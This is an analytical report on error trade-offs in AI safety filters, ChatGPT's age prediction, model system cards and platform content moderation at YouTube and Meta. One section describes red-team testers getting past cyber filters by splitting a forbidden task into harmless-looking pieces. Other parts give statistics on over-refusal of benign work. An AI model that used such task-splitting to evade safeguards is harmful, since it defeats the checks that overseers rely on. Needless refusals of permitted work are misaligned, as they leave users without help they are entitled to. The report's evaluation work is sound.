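In May 2026 OpenAI asked European lawmakers to require AI companies to apply a more protective default whenever they cannot tell "with sufficient confidence" whether a user is under 18. The proposal appears in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* (2026), a counterpart to OpenAI's earlier Teen Safety Blueprint. The proposal doesn't define sufficient confidence, so a company could comply with such a law at almost any threshold.

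In August OpenAI renamed and expanded the under-18 experience. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users are placed in it if the system estimates that they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. The announcement doesn't cover users whose age the system is unsure about. OpenAI may still treat them as minors by default, but someone with a 30% chance of being a minor would probably be placed in the teen experience under the 2025 wording and not under the 2026 wording.

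### What the system looks at and what it changes

The prediction model uses the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics that users talk about. OpenAI can revise a prediction, so an account can move to teen mode after months in adult mode.

A flagged account keeps working, but ChatGPT limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting. Altman also said that teenagers would not get help writing about suicide, even in creative work, but that an adult writing a story about it should. An adult novelist mistaken for a teenager could therefore lose help with a chapter, while someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets might never notice the change.

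An adult can appeal in the account settings by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After someone verifies their age, OpenAI stops running predictions on the account.

In January OpenAI said that wrongly flagged users would "always" have a quick way to verify their age. By late November its help page offered verification at any time only to adults whom a new prediction had moved out of adult mode. OpenAI told people in other situations to check whether the option was available on their account.

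Where it is available, the appeal makes a false positive less costly, much as Anthropic's fallback does.

### Adults who complained

Adults wrongly flagged as minors started complaining soon after the rollout. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers were placed in teen mode, and that the problem went back to tests a couple of months earlier. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage subjects may trigger a flag, even for long-time subscribers to the most expensive plan.

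Many users objected mainly to the appeal process. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for one. A count of successful appeals leaves out users who refuse to appeal, which is one reason appeals are a biased measure of error.

These complaints show that false positives happen, but not how often. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 900 million of them were adults, wrongly flagging 0.1% would affect 900,000 people, easily enough to produce many forum complaints, and wrongly flagging 10% would affect 90 million. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many accounts it flags and how many of their owners then prove they are adults. The second number would be a minimum for the number of false positives.

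### The 12% figure

A teenager whom the system mistakes for an adult gets fewer restrictions and has no reason to report the error. The only known rate for this error comes from a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, the *Journal* found that the system had at one point misidentified underage users as adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI told the newspaper that its algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

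The figure came out because OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" that would allow erotic text chats. A miss would have given a minor access to erotica, which is worse than access to the ordinary adult version of ChatGPT. OpenAI dropped the plan later that month. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) lists the age errors among OpenAI's reasons, along with investor and staff concerns. The decision is some evidence that OpenAI takes misses seriously, although the company also had commercial reasons to drop the plan.

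Axios gives the error rate as "exceeding 10%", as does Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*, which draws on the *Financial Times*, but neither specifies which error this is. If it is the share of all users whom the system misclassified, the figure is almost useless. The *Journal* put the number of teenagers using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, or roughly 10% of all users. A system that labelled everyone an adult would therefore misclassify only about 10% of users, yet fail to identify any minors.

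The 12% figure is more specific, but "at one point" could mean an early prototype or the version that OpenAI released. It is also unclear which minors OpenAI tested the system on, or how it knew their real ages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* combines the rate with the 100 million teenagers and concludes that millions could have got access. Multiplying the two gives 12 million, but this assumes that the rate applies to all of them. Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up go into teen mode whatever the model predicts, so its misses matter only for those who lied.

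For that group the miss rate could be much higher than 12%. The age a user gives is one of the model's inputs, so truthful teenagers are easy to classify. If OpenAI measured the 12% on a sample that included many of them, they would have lowered the average. The average also doesn't show how the miss rate varies by age. Misclassifying 12% of minors as adults is much less worrying if nearly all of those misclassified are 17 than if many are 13.

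### Does a 12% miss rate break the promise?

The rate at which the system misses minors does not show how often it flags adults as minors. Among 10,000 users, of whom 1,000 are minors, the system would miss 120 minors. It might also flag 90 of the 9,000 adults (a false-positive rate of 1%) or 1,800 of them (20%), and OpenAI has published nothing that distinguishes these cases.

Even both error rates together would not show whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the promise is about how it chooses between settings. Suppose a stricter setting would have missed 60 fewer minors. The 12% figure does not show how many more adults that setting would have put in teen mode. If the number were 600, OpenAI could reject the setting and still count a miss as up to ten times as bad as a false positive. If it were 30, rejecting the setting would mean that OpenAI considered a wrongly restricted adult at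 least twice as bad as a missed minor, which is the opposite of what it promised.

If the model's scores were calibrated, a published threshold would let outsiders work out how OpenAI weighs the two possible errors. Treating someone as an adult only when the model is at least 90% sure implies that mistaking a minor for an adult is 9 times as bad as mistaking an adult for a minor. Requiring 99% certainty implies that it is 99 times as bad, and requiring 51% implies that the two errors are about equally bad. An operator could describe any of these policies as defaulting to teen mode when it isn't confident, so that description alone doesn't reveal the weighting.

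The other half of the 2025 promise, about "incomplete information", is a little more informative. If OpenAI knew nothing about a user, its best estimate of the chance that they were a minor would be the share of minors among all users, or about 10%. Taken literally, the promise puts that person in teen mode, which makes sense only if a miss is at least nine times as bad as a false positive. That ratio would have to be higher for someone who had given an adult age, because such people are less likely to be minors.

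### A test with adult accounts

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI doesn't apply the promise that literally. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT's teen protections in August and September 2026, including on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that testers posing as teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week. They wrote about starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, but no account switched to teen mode. The accounts stayed in adult mode even after the testers said repeatedly that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it in its replies. According to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, ChatGPT never asked any of the testers to verify their age.

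If OpenAI really defaulted to teen mode whenever it was in doubt, an account whose owner keeps claiming to be 13 should be put in that mode. Perhaps the system gives a stated adult age a lot of weight, needs more than a week of history, or makes little use of what people write.

The test doesn't measure the miss rate, though. The testers were only pretending to be teenagers, and their hours of activity and other habits may have looked adult, in which case the model correctly classified them as adults. All the accounts were also based in the San Francisco Bay Area. A better test would recruit real teenagers, with their parents' consent, have them use accounts with adult birth dates, and count how many the system had flagged after one week, one month and three months. Testing a matching group of adults would measure the false-positive rate.

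### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's rollout post, August announcement and help page contain no threshold or error rate for age prediction. The August announcement points to new under-18 evaluations in OpenAI's system cards, but these measure how its models respond on sensitive subjects to users already known to be teenagers. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published the same day, Torney and Radesky wrote that outsiders didn't know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or gave a false age.

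No regulator appears to have published a rate either, though a court case may eventually produce one. The attorney general of Texas sued OpenAI and Altman in October 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026) reports that the allegations include inadequate age checks.

### Estimating age from a face

Outsiders know far more about systems that estimate age from a photograph than about OpenAI's. Photo-based systems are easier to test because a laboratory can run them on pictures of people whose ages it knows. To test OpenAI's system in the same way, a laboratory would need months of account history from people of known age, which OpenAI holds.

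The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published such a test in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification* (2024). It ran six companies' algorithms on about 11.5 million photographs from four government collections, including visa applications and police mugshots. On visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 years in NIST's previous test in 2014. No algorithm was best in every case, and errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's.

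When age estimates are off by three years on average, a shop or website that admitted everyone who looked 18 would let in many 17-year-olds. The usual remedy is a challenge age, a cut-off set well above the legal age. British shops that follow the "Challenge 25" policy ask any customer who looks under 25 for ID, although the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. NIST reports how age-estimation algorithms perform under the same rule.

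A challenge age is a declared asymmetry expressed as a number. The operator publicly accepts that it will inconvenience many adults in their early twenties in order to admit fewer minors, and anyone can see how wide the margin is. The table gives rough calculations of the margin's effect, assuming that estimates are right on average and that errors follow a bell curve with a mean size of 3.1 years (a standard deviation of about 3.9). NIST's measured rates differ between algorithms and types of photograph.

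| True age | Admitted if cut-off is 18 | Admitted if cut-off is 21 | Admitted if cut-off is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22% | 6% | 0.5% |
| 17 | 40% | 15% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| 25 | 96% | 85% | 50% |
| 30 | Over 99% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 stops nearly all the 17-year-olds, but it also makes nine in ten 20-year-olds show ID. Whether that is a good trade depends on the customers' ages. If 100 17-year-olds and 1,000 30-year-olds try to get in, the higher cut-off stops about 38 more minors and challenges about 98 more adults, or 2.6 adults per minor. If the adults are all 20, it challenges about 600 more of them, or 16 per minor. A challenge age alone therefore doesn't determine a cost ratio, but anyone with NIST's error rates and a rough idea of the customers' ages can calculate one.

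Australia ran its own trial of age checks before banning under-16s from having accounts on major social media platforms in December 2025. The government commissioned a British testing body, the Age Check Certification Scheme, to assess products from dozens of companies. The final report, published in September 2025, concluded that age checks could be done "privately, efficiently and effectively", but that no single method suited every case. In June 2025, the Australian broadcaster ABC had reported early results in which face scans placed school students within 18 months of their real age in only 85% of cases. Even an error of less than 18 months can make a 15-year-old appear to be 16. The trial's solution was to use a second method, such as an ID check, for people whose estimated age was close to the limit.

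ChatGPT's appeal process may involve a face estimate too, since Persona accepts a selfie alone in some countries. A young-looking 19-year-old could fail it and have to produce an ID. OpenAI's help page doesn't give the estimated age needed to pass.

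## What model cards and system cards say about error rates

Developers could publish their filters' error rates in the documents that accompany each new model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues proposed a standard form for these documents, the model card, so that prospective users could compare models on fairness as well as performance. Developers were to explain their choice of any decision threshold and report results separately for different groups, because a detector that wrongly flags 1% of all comments may wrongly flag 10% of those written by one minority. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposal included two finished examples, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. The toxic-comment detector is similar to today's safety filters.

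*Value Cards* (2020), a toolkit for teaching students about the social effects of machine learning, adapted the model card. Students get cards listing the accuracy, false-positive rate and false-negative rate of eight models, and discuss which they would use. A student's choice reveals something about how they weigh the errors, because the rejected models are also visible. Companies usually publish a card only for the model they picked, without the alternatives they rejected.

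### Three recent cards

AI companies now publish system cards that are much longer than Mitchell and colleagues' model cards. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 has more than 200 pages. The table compares it with OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. All three companies have released newer models since. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists an October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon, so the Gemini column shows an example of Google's format, not its latest results.

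| | Anthropic: Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | No number for the cyber filters, only a "wider safety margin" | A stricter refusal boundary for users flagged as high risk | Not part of the score table |
| Harmless requests refused | Model alone: 0% by API, 0.34% on claude.ai. Cyber filters: block rates on defensive work | A chart of helpfulness on legitimate requests, for the model alone | Change since Gemini 3.0 Pro |
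| Harmful requests caught | Cyber filters "fully saturate" the test | Share of hard prompts handled safely, for the model alone | Change since Gemini 3.0 Pro |
| Test set | Prompts in 16 policy areas and seven languages; sampled traffic for some cyber tests | Conversations modelled on difficult production cases | Automated tests on text, images and several languages |
| Prevalence | Not given for the cyber tests | A warning that error rates don't represent average traffic | Not part of the score table |
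| Outside testing | Three firms looked for ways past the cyber filters | SecureBio tested biology skills and refusals; Irregular tested hacking skills | Not part of the score table |
| Stated preference | To "block some benign or borderline uses out of an abundance of caution" | "More conservative" refusals for flagged users | "Keeping unjustified refusals low" |

Google's format is the least informative because it gives each safety score as a change from the previous model, such as 0.10 percentage points for text. If 0.2% of the previous model's answers broke the rules, a change of that size could halve that rate or raise it by half, but it would hardly matter if 20% did. Google DeepMind says that full results are in separate safety reports, which the cards summarise.

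OpenAI's chart plots both relevant measures, with safe handling of harmful requests on one axis and helpfulness on legitimate ones on the other. OpenAI reports a "Pareto improvement" over its earlier models, meaning that neither measure got worse and at least one got better. This doesn't show which error OpenAI would rather make, because the company didn't have to accept a worse result on either measure.

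### Refusals with the filters switched off

The Fable 5.1 card reports that the model refused 0% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects sent through the API (the interface for developers). Anthropic ran this test without its production filters, so the figure covers only the model's own refusals, though a reader could easily mistake it for the false-positive rate of the whole system.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different filters, so the difference between their scores roughly shows how much the filters lower performance. paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The filters probably interrupted more than 5.1% of the tasks, because the gap doesn't count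 interrupted tasks that the fallback model solved or that Mythos 5.1 also failed.

The tests without filters report both error rates at two settings, which is rare. The model was tested through the API with no system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) and on claude.ai with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes safety instructions. With those instructions, unsafe responses to harmful prompts fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, and refusals of harmless prompts rose from 0% to 0.34%.

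The number of extra refusals per unsafe response avoided is 0.34/4.86, or about 0.07, multiplied by the number of harmless requests for each harmful one. That would be about 70 extra refusals if one request in 1,000 were harmful, and about 700 if one in 10,000 were. If Anthropic knowingly accepted that trade, it considers an unsafe response at least that many times as bad as a needless refusal. This estimate is rough because test prompts differ from real traffic and a system prompt does more than adjust caution. Anthropic also graded responses to harmful prompts strictly, counting some as unsafe even though they discouraged the harm.

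### Why a test-set rate isn't the rate on traffic

A false-positive rate on real traffic is a weighted average. If $w_k$ is the share of harmless traffic that is of type $k$, and $f_k$ is the share of that type that the filter flags, then

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

A benchmark has its own weights, as the 120-question test of Fable 5 did.

A filter's measured error rate can vary greatly with the prompts it is tested on. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on an earlier generation of filters, reports that they raised the share of production traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. Their false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark. On chemistry questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 26.05%, almost 70 times the production figure.

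All three figures can be right. If 1% of harmless traffic resembled the MMLU chemistry questions and 0.1% resembled the GPQA ones, together they would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate. That rate could stay very low even if a quarter of graduate chemists' questions were blocked.

The production figure includes correct refusals, as Anthropic's session figure for Fable 5 did. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, correct refusals account for at most 0.01 of the 0.38 percentage points, so the figure closely approximates the false-positive rate for Anthropic's users at the time.

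In the same research, larger classifiers had lower false-positive rates on the chemistry questions at equal robustness to attack. The reduction therefore came from a better detector rather than a higher threshold.

Fable 5's filters also affected some benchmarks much more than others. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, in which Opus 4.8 retried whatever Fable 5 refused. When Vals AI counted those refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. The company's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

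OpenAI's test conversations also differ from production traffic because OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". This selection makes it hard to compare models, because a new model will tend to do better than the old one on a collection of the old one's failures, even if it is no better overall. OpenAI makes a similar point about its jailbreak tests, where it expected older models to do worse because the prompts were designed to work against them.

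Readers can sometimes calculate a refusal rate from other figures. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on 156 questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, and its "refusal-adjusted" score was 63.46%. If the adjustment excludes refused questions, as it does in SecureBio's tests in the same card, the model refused about 24% of the 156 questions. Those refusals were mistakes only if OpenAI wanted the model to answer the questions.

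### Who decides what was harmful

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cyber filters on real traffic. It sampled cybersecurity sessions from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the new filters would block. They blocked far fewer than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Opus 5's. This result is much closer to a false-positive rate on traffic than any exam-question test is, but it covers only security work, and the language model that picked out the defensive sessions was applying Anthropic's own policy.

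Another test, on finding software vulnerabilities, used a sample of traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked out. The sample therefore excludes harmful requests that the probes missed. If the filters also miss those requests, the test will overstate how well they catch harm.

Anthropic says the filters "fully saturate" a test on a broader set of harmful examples, which suggests recall at or near 100%. This result can't show whether a wide safety margin is needed, because a less strict filter might also catch everything. Anthropic's test with an automated attacker is more useful. The attacker could call the model up to 400 times and change its approach after each block, and Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5 did. Since Fable 5.1 also blocked less defensive work, the detector has probably improved, though some of the reduction in blocking must come from the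 narrower scope.

The number of misses that outside firms found depends on how one defines a miss. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing, sent over 6,500 requests and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and decided that its policy permitted what Fable 5.1 had done in all 11. In ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into pieces that were harmless on their own. Four of those ten cases ended in a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Judging each request separately therefore gives no misses, while judging by the outcome gives up to four.

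OpenAI assesses cyber risk at the level of whole operations and campaigns. In biology, it is less concerned about a single answer that slips past one layer of defence, because it thinks an attacker would need tailored help at many steps. This implies that most individual misses do little harm, so a miss rate per request would be a poor measure of the danger, even if OpenAI published one.

Outsiders can count both kinds of error if they have items they already know to be harmful or benign. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked Claude models to screen toxic and benign biological sequences and recorded how often each model refused.

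| Model | Toxins refused | Benign sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but also far more benign sequences, so it would have seemed the better choice if only toxins had been tested. The researchers caution that refusing to examine a sequence isn't the same as recognising it as dangerous. Measured recall differed about tenfold depending on whether they counted refusals as detections or excluded them.

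### What reviewers and regulators ask for

Independent reviews of system cards have focused on questions other than error rates. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety, counted 122 pages in an Anthropic card from that year, of which 36 covered frontier risks and two covered external evaluations. Page counts give some indication of effort, but a reader could learn more from a single page that reported two error rates.

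*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers concluded that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, large computing budgets or versions of the model that the public can't use. They found similar practices at the other companies, and judged Anthropic more open than its rivals in some respects. The findings that Simula highlights are about benchmarks and safety regressions, not how often the filters are wrong.

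The law doesn't fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily, has them send a detailed report on each model to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Neither prescribes a false-positive rate, a miss rate or a threshold for misuse filters. Both are about large-scale harm, so they give developers reasons to document misses. A biology student whose homework gets blocked is outside their purpose. (The EU does require accuracy figures from online platforms, under a different law.)

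Developers also have a security reason for disclosing less. OpenAI describes the safeguards section of its card as a public summary of an internal report containing details that could help attackers. This is a reasonable argument for withholding exact thresholds and the techniques that get through. It is a much weaker argument for withholding false-positive rates, since knowing how often a filter blocks chemistry homework would hardly help anyone get past it.

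### Open classifiers and the F1 score

Some developers release the safety classifier itself, so that anyone can download and run it. In October 2025 OpenAI released two called gpt-oss-safeguard, which read a written policy and label content according to it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives neither precision nor recall for them. It reports F1 scores, which combine the two into one number:

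$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and misses. The last two enter the formula in exactly the same way, so swapping a miss for a false positive changes the score only through $TP$. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 82.9% on a set of moderation examples that OpenAI published in 2022. Two very different detectors could get that score on a test with 1,000 violations:

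| | Strict detector | Lenient detector |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 990 | 713 |
| Misses | 10 | 287 |
| False positives | About 400 | About 7 |
| F1 | 82.9% | 82.9% |

An operator would choose the strict detector over the lenient one if they feared misses more than wrongful removals, but the F1 score gives no reason to prefer either detector.

The report's other measure, multi-policy accuracy, is even harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it gave the model at once or separate the two kinds of error. OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if it was right on every policy the model was given, and the larger model achieved this 46.3% of the time. If errors on the policies were independent, the model would have been right on each one about 86% of the time with five policies, or about 93% with ten.

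But outsiders can run an open classifier on their own labelled examples and count both kinds of error, instead of relying on the developer's choice of measure. They can then make the policy stricter and count again. SEA-SafeguardBench could try different cut-offs on ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard because both are open. Unlike a filter on a company's servers, a downloaded copy doesn't change, so someone else can repeat the test a year later.

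These tests measure the open model, not the moderation system used in ChatGPT. Internally, OpenAI uses a related model, Safety Reasoner, which scored 52.2% on the multi-policy test. Because it is slow and expensive to run, smaller classifiers decide which content it checks. If those classifiers forwarded 90% of violations and Safety Reasoner caught 90% of the violations it received, the system would catch 81% of all violations. An outsider with only the open model can't measure either rate.

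## YouTube in 2020 and Meta in 2025: platforms that announced opposite preferences

Large online platforms publish counts of removals and mistakes from the systems their users deal with, which AI developers mostly don't do. Two platforms have also announced which kind of mistake they preferred. In 2020, when the pandemic sent its reviewers home, YouTube chose to remove too much. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, chose to remove less, accepting that it would miss more violations.

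### YouTube's wider net

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to check them. *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (YouTube, 2020) explained that a shortage of reviewers had left the company with two options. It could remove only what the remaining staff could check, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up. Or it could let the software remove many videos unchecked, knowing that some would be harmless. YouTube chose the second, "because responsibility is our top priority".

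YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety in particular, and its removals of suspected material in those areas more than tripled. It also reduced the harm that mistaken removals did to creators. It didn't issue a strike (a formal penalty) for a removal that no person had reviewed unless it was very confident about the removal, and it put extra resources into appeals.

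Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) gives the totals before and after the change. The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
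| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.4% |

(TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* puts the first quarter's removals at 5.6 million, which fits YouTube's own "more than double" better. The last row still comes to 0.7%.)

Creators appealed about as often as before but won twice as often. Either lowering the threshold for removing videos or losing human reviewers would be expected to produce this result, and YouTube had done some of both.

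### Why appeals give only a floor

The 1.4% is the minimum share of removals that were mistakes, because it counts a wrongly removed video only if the owner appealed and won. Owners of about 97% of the removed videos never appealed, and outsiders don't know how many of those videos were harmless. The appeal data are consistent with any share from 1.4%, if none were harmless, to 98.6%, if all were, though neither extreme is believable.

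Creators who think they broke no rule are more likely to appeal, so mistakes are probably more common among appealed removals than among the rest. Applying the 50% success rate to all removals would therefore probably overstate the number of mistakes, giving 5.7 million.

Many owners also had little reason to appeal. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also waived strikes, which gave creators one less reason to contest a removal, so the appeal count may have missed more mistakes in the same quarter that mistakes rose.

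The true number of false positives was probably far above 161,000. YouTube said that its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by the software each quarter. Any video that reviewers would have cleared, but that the software now removed without a human check, was a false positive.

The number of videos reinstated on appeal is a reliable minimum for wrongful removals only if YouTube judged the appeals correctly, since a lenient reviewer might reinstate videos that did break the rules. YouTube also gave no estimate of how many harmful videos it would have missed without the policy, even though the policy's whole purpose was to catch them. Without that estimate, outsiders can't calculate how many wrongful removals YouTube accepted for each additional harmful video it caught.

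Facebook also sent reviewers home. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals for child sexual abuse dropped by almost half and its removals of suicide-related content by 79%, and interprets this as a preference for removing less. But Facebook may just have had nobody to check the flags. YouGov later reported that YouTube was bringing its human moderators back after the software had removed too much.

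### Meta chooses the other error

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a video that the company had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (transcribed in Hendrix 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). Meta would tune its filters to require much higher confidence before removing anything. Zuckerberg called this a trade-off in which Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts. Operators rarely state the downside of their preference so plainly, although Zuckerberg put no number on it.

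Meta changed the scope of its enforcement and its detector at the same time as its threshold. It dropped restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. It would limit its filters to illegal and high-severity violations, and act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said Meta would use language models for a second opinion on some content before removing it.

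Meta then published a series of error figures. *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) describe error reductions in the United States. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) has the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. The last two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which covers late 2025 despite its title, and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

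| Period | What Meta reported | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | One to two in ten removals may have been mistakes | Excludes large spam attacks |
| Q1 2025 | Mistakes cut in half since Q4 2024 | United States |
| Q2 2025 | Mistakes cut by more than 75% "on a weekly basis" | United States |
| Q3 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| Q4 2025 | Mistake rate steady, but a bug briefly more than doubled false positives | Worldwide |
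| End of H1 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The precision figures show less improvement than the falling counts of mistakes do. Between December 2024 and mid-2026, the share of removals that were mistakes roughly halved if it started at 20%, but barely changed if it started at 10%. Instagram's improvement since late 2025 is clearer, with mistakes falling from up to 13% of removals to about 8%.

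### How Meta measures precision

Meta bases these figures on labeled samples, not appeals. According to *Precision*, Meta's page on its method, the company samples content it has acted on, and people label each item as violating its policies or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta then estimates the share of all removals that were correct, with a 95% range for sampling error.

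Sampling removals is much better than counting appeals, because the samples can include removals that nobody contested. If YouTube's error rate had been about the same as Meta's in late 2025, about one removal in ten, it would have wrongly removed over 1.1 million videos in that pandemic quarter, seven times as many as it reinstated.

The method also takes little work, because a simple random sample of about 3,500 removals is enough to measure a precision of 90% to within one percentage point. But an outsider can't repeat the exercise, because the removed posts are no longer public. Meta supplies both the rules and the labels, so the figure measures how consistently the company applies its own policies. The figure covers only "the majority" of enforcement actions.

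Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains how the company uses precision to calculate the number of mistaken removals. The company measures precision for each kind of violation, multiplies the share of removals that were mistaken by the number of removals of that kind, and adds up the results. Calculating each kind separately matters because Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam items a quarter, but fewer than 10 million items for violence and incitement.

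Suppose Facebook removes 300 million spam items with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 70% precision. It makes 15 million mistakes on spam and 2.4 million on violence, and its overall precision is 94.4%. Applying that overall figure to the violent posts would give about 450,000 mistakes, less than a fifth of the true number. Similarly, Facebook's precision for political speech or satire could be much lower than its actual overall figure of 91%.

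Precision is weak evidence of where Meta set its thresholds. If Meta removed every post whose calibrated score was above a single threshold, an average precision of 91% would show only that the threshold was no higher than 91%. It could be 91%, which would mean Meta treats a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as a miss, or 50%, which would mean it treats them as equally bad. In practice, Meta has many thresholds, and people make some of the decisions.

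### Did mistakes fall by more than 90%?

Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes* (2025), a machine-written news summary, cites Meta's third-quarter report for a worldwide drop of more than 90% in weekly enforcement mistakes since January. That figure isn't in Meta's report. Meta wrote only that the trend of the first two quarters had continued, and the larger of those two quarters' reductions was 75%, in the United States.

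Outsiders can still check the claim against the published numbers. The number of mistakes is the number of removals multiplied by the share that were mistaken. That share went from between 10% and 20% in December 2024 to roughly 10% in the third quarter of 2025, so at best it halved. For mistakes to fall by 90%, removals would have had to fall by 80% if the share halved (half of one fifth is one tenth), or by 90% if the share didn't improve.

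Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025. That is a large drop, but at about half it is well short of 80%. Facebook's removals for hateful content, at 3.4 million, were the lowest since 2018.

The false-positive counts for the third quarter support the same conclusion. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* puts them at more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over 570,000 a day combined. If fewer than 10% of Facebook's removals were mistakes, 36.5 million mistakes means at least 365 million removals. For 365 million to be an 80% fall, Facebook would have had to remove over 1.8 billion items in the last quarter of 2024, two and a half times its spam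 removals. Spam is by far the larger of the two categories in Meta's example, so the other categories are unlikely to account for the rest.

Working backwards gives an even less plausible result. If the 52.7 million mistakes remained after a 90% cut, Meta would previously have been making 527 million a quarter, or nearly 6 million a day. If one to two in ten removals were mistakes, it would have been removing roughly 30 to 60 million items a day, but Meta described its removals in December 2024 as "millions".

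The evidence doesn't support an 80% fall in removals. If the 90% figure has any basis, it must count something different from the published totals. It may treat spam differently, since Meta left large spam attacks out of its December estimate but uses spam as an example of what goes into the false-positive count. It may also compare one bad week with one good week, or cover only the automated systems that Meta audited, some of which stopped making mistakes because Meta switched them off. A 75% fall in mistakes is much more plausible, because removals and the mistaken share could each have halved.

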